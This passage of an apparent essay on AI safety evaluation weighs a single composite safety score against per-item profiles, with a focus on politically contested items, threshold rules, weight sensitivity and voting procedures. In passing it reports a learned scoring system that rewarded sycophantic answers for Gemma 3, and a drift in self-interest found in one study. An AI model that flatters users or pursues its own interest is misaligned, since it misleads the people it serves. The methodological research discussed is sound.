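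Another option is to estimate the weights from judgments about which answers are better. Gaebler and colleagues did this to turn Anthropic's constitution into a scoring system. Three models each ranked candidate answers by the constitution's principles, and the researchers calculated the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. For Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, so more sycophantic answers scored higher even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers could find and correct this mistake because sycophancy was a separate item with an agreed direction. They couldn't have called a positive weight on liberal arguments a mistake on the same grounds, because people don't agree on whether an answer should contain more or fewer of them.

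### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to want a single score. Most people won't read forty separate results. Yu and colleagues write that traditional benchmarks combine performance into a single score, which lets researchers rank models on leaderboards and encourages competition. If safety has no comparable score, companies may compete on abilities that have one instead.

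A fixed score can also make companies more accountable. A company with forty results can advertise the five best and say little about the rest. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that laws and standards increasingly call for safety evaluations without specifying what counts as valid evidence, which leaves developers free to choose the prompts, scorers and thresholds. A formula that an outside body publishes before the tests would take away much of that freedom and make a bad result harder to explain away.

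The most serious argument for a single score is that decisions require trade-offs anyway. A company has to decide whether to release a model, and a government agency has to choose one of several bids. If nobody writes down the weights, the people deciding will still weigh the results against each other, perhaps inconsistently and with no record. With an explicit formula, critics can at least see the weights and dispute them.

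These arguments are convincing for items with an agreed direction. People may disagree about how to weigh truthfulness against refusing harmful requests, but a model that improves on both has improved by everyone's standards, and its combined score will rise under any positive weights. For a contested item, people disagree about which direction is an improvement, so whoever includes it in the formula makes a political choice on behalf of everyone who uses the score.

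Many decisions also don't need a sum. Engineers in other fields often set a maximum acceptable rate of dangerous failures, and a company could require at least 0.88 on refusing harm and 0.80 on truthfulness. Both A and B would pass. With minimum requirements, a model can't make up for dangerous answers with good ones elsewhere, and nobody has to score political lean on the same scale as help with poisons.

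### Keeping contested items separate

The simplest remedy is to leave contested items out of the composite. This turns A's clear lead into a near tie, with B ahead by 0.86 to 0.85, which fairly describes two models that differ mainly in their politics. But the published result then omits the political difference, which many users would want to know about.

A *profile* reports the items side by side without adding them up. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately, and Fisher and colleagues' "political nutrition label" would do the same for different political leanings. For the two invented models, a profile could look like this:

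| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Answers factual questions truthfully | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Agrees with left-leaning statements | 70% | 40% |
| Disagrees with left-leaning statements | 30% | 0% |
| Sets out both sides | 0% | 60% |

Readers can see that B is at least as good on both agreed items and that the models behave very differently on political ones. The last three rows are percentages of all answers and have no better direction, so printing them under a separate heading would help. A profile also makes a change in one behavior easier to notice, such as the drift in self-interest that Kaplan found even though the overall score barely changed.

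Profiles have drawbacks, however. They often fail to rank models, because each model is better on some items. Readers may also add up the numbers themselves, weighting them equally and keeping whatever signs the table uses. And more detailed results require more detailed grading. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) argues for judging task success, compliance with policy, risk and refusal separately instead of giving one pass or fail. In a pilot, Reynolds labeled 11 of 54 answers as partial successes. Three AI judges were each tested with two different amounts of information, and none recognized more than two of the 11 in either test. The pilot used only 18 prompts and one person's labels, but it suggests that splitting a score into finer parts can make each part less reliable.

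If an organization still wants a composite, it can publish the result under several combinations of weights and directions, as in the first table of this example. Stating where the ranking changes is even more useful. Readers learn much more from "A ranks first if agreement with left-leaning statements counts as good and has more than 3.2% of the weight" than from "A scores 0.80". If one model ranks first under every combination that people seriously propose, the dispute about weights doesn't affect the choice. The organization has to fix the list of combinations in advance, though, or it can add and remove them until its favorite wins.

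Developers can also keep political lean separate during training. Gaebler and colleagues treated it as an adjustable setting in their scoring system. Raising the setting increased the weight on developing conservative arguments and reduced the weight on developing liberal ones by the same amount, leaving all other weights unchanged. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-scoring candidate answer to each training prompt.

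The three models the researchers trained this way moved in the intended direction, even on political topics absent from the training data. Two of them covered at least as wide a range as the existing models they tested for comparison. The models' compliance with harmful requests stayed fairly stable. But political leaning and helpfulness weren't fully separated, because increasing the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when its political setting was strongly conservative.

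The experiment shows that a developer can make a model safe without accepting a particular lean, at least with models of this size. Because safety and lean can vary largely independently, a score that combines them is also harder to defend. The developer still has to choose a setting for the lean, and Gaebler and colleagues say their method does not determine whose values a model should reflect.

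### Letting people choose the weights

The people affected by a score could decide how to calculate it. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study voting rules for the related problem of deciding which of several options a society finds acceptable. Each voter says how much they like each option and which ones they could accept. The researchers want to exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better option is available.

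The *disapproval veto core* is a proposed rule for protecting minorities. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the voters can block an option if no member accepts it and all members prefer more than a share $1 - s$ of the options to it. Larger groups can block more options.

For safety scores, the options could be the four treatments of the political item in the example of Models A and B. Suppose that 40% of voters are liberals who would never accept counting disagreement as good, and 40% are conservatives who would never accept counting agreement as good. Each group prefers the other three options, or 75% of the list, to the one it rejects. Since 75% is more than $1 - 0.4 = 60\%$, each group can block the option it rejects. Rewarding an even split and leaving the item out remain. Under simple majority approval, the liberals could have kept their favorite if the other 20% of voters had also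 accepted it.

This procedure finds acceptable options but doesn't choose among them. In the example, someone still has to choose between the two that remain, though both happen to put Model B first. The list of options can also be unfair, so whoever writes it needs as much scrutiny as whoever counts the votes. If somebody added five slightly different versions of counting agreement as good, there would be nine options. The conservatives could block only the three they all considered worst, so three of the six versions they reject would survive.
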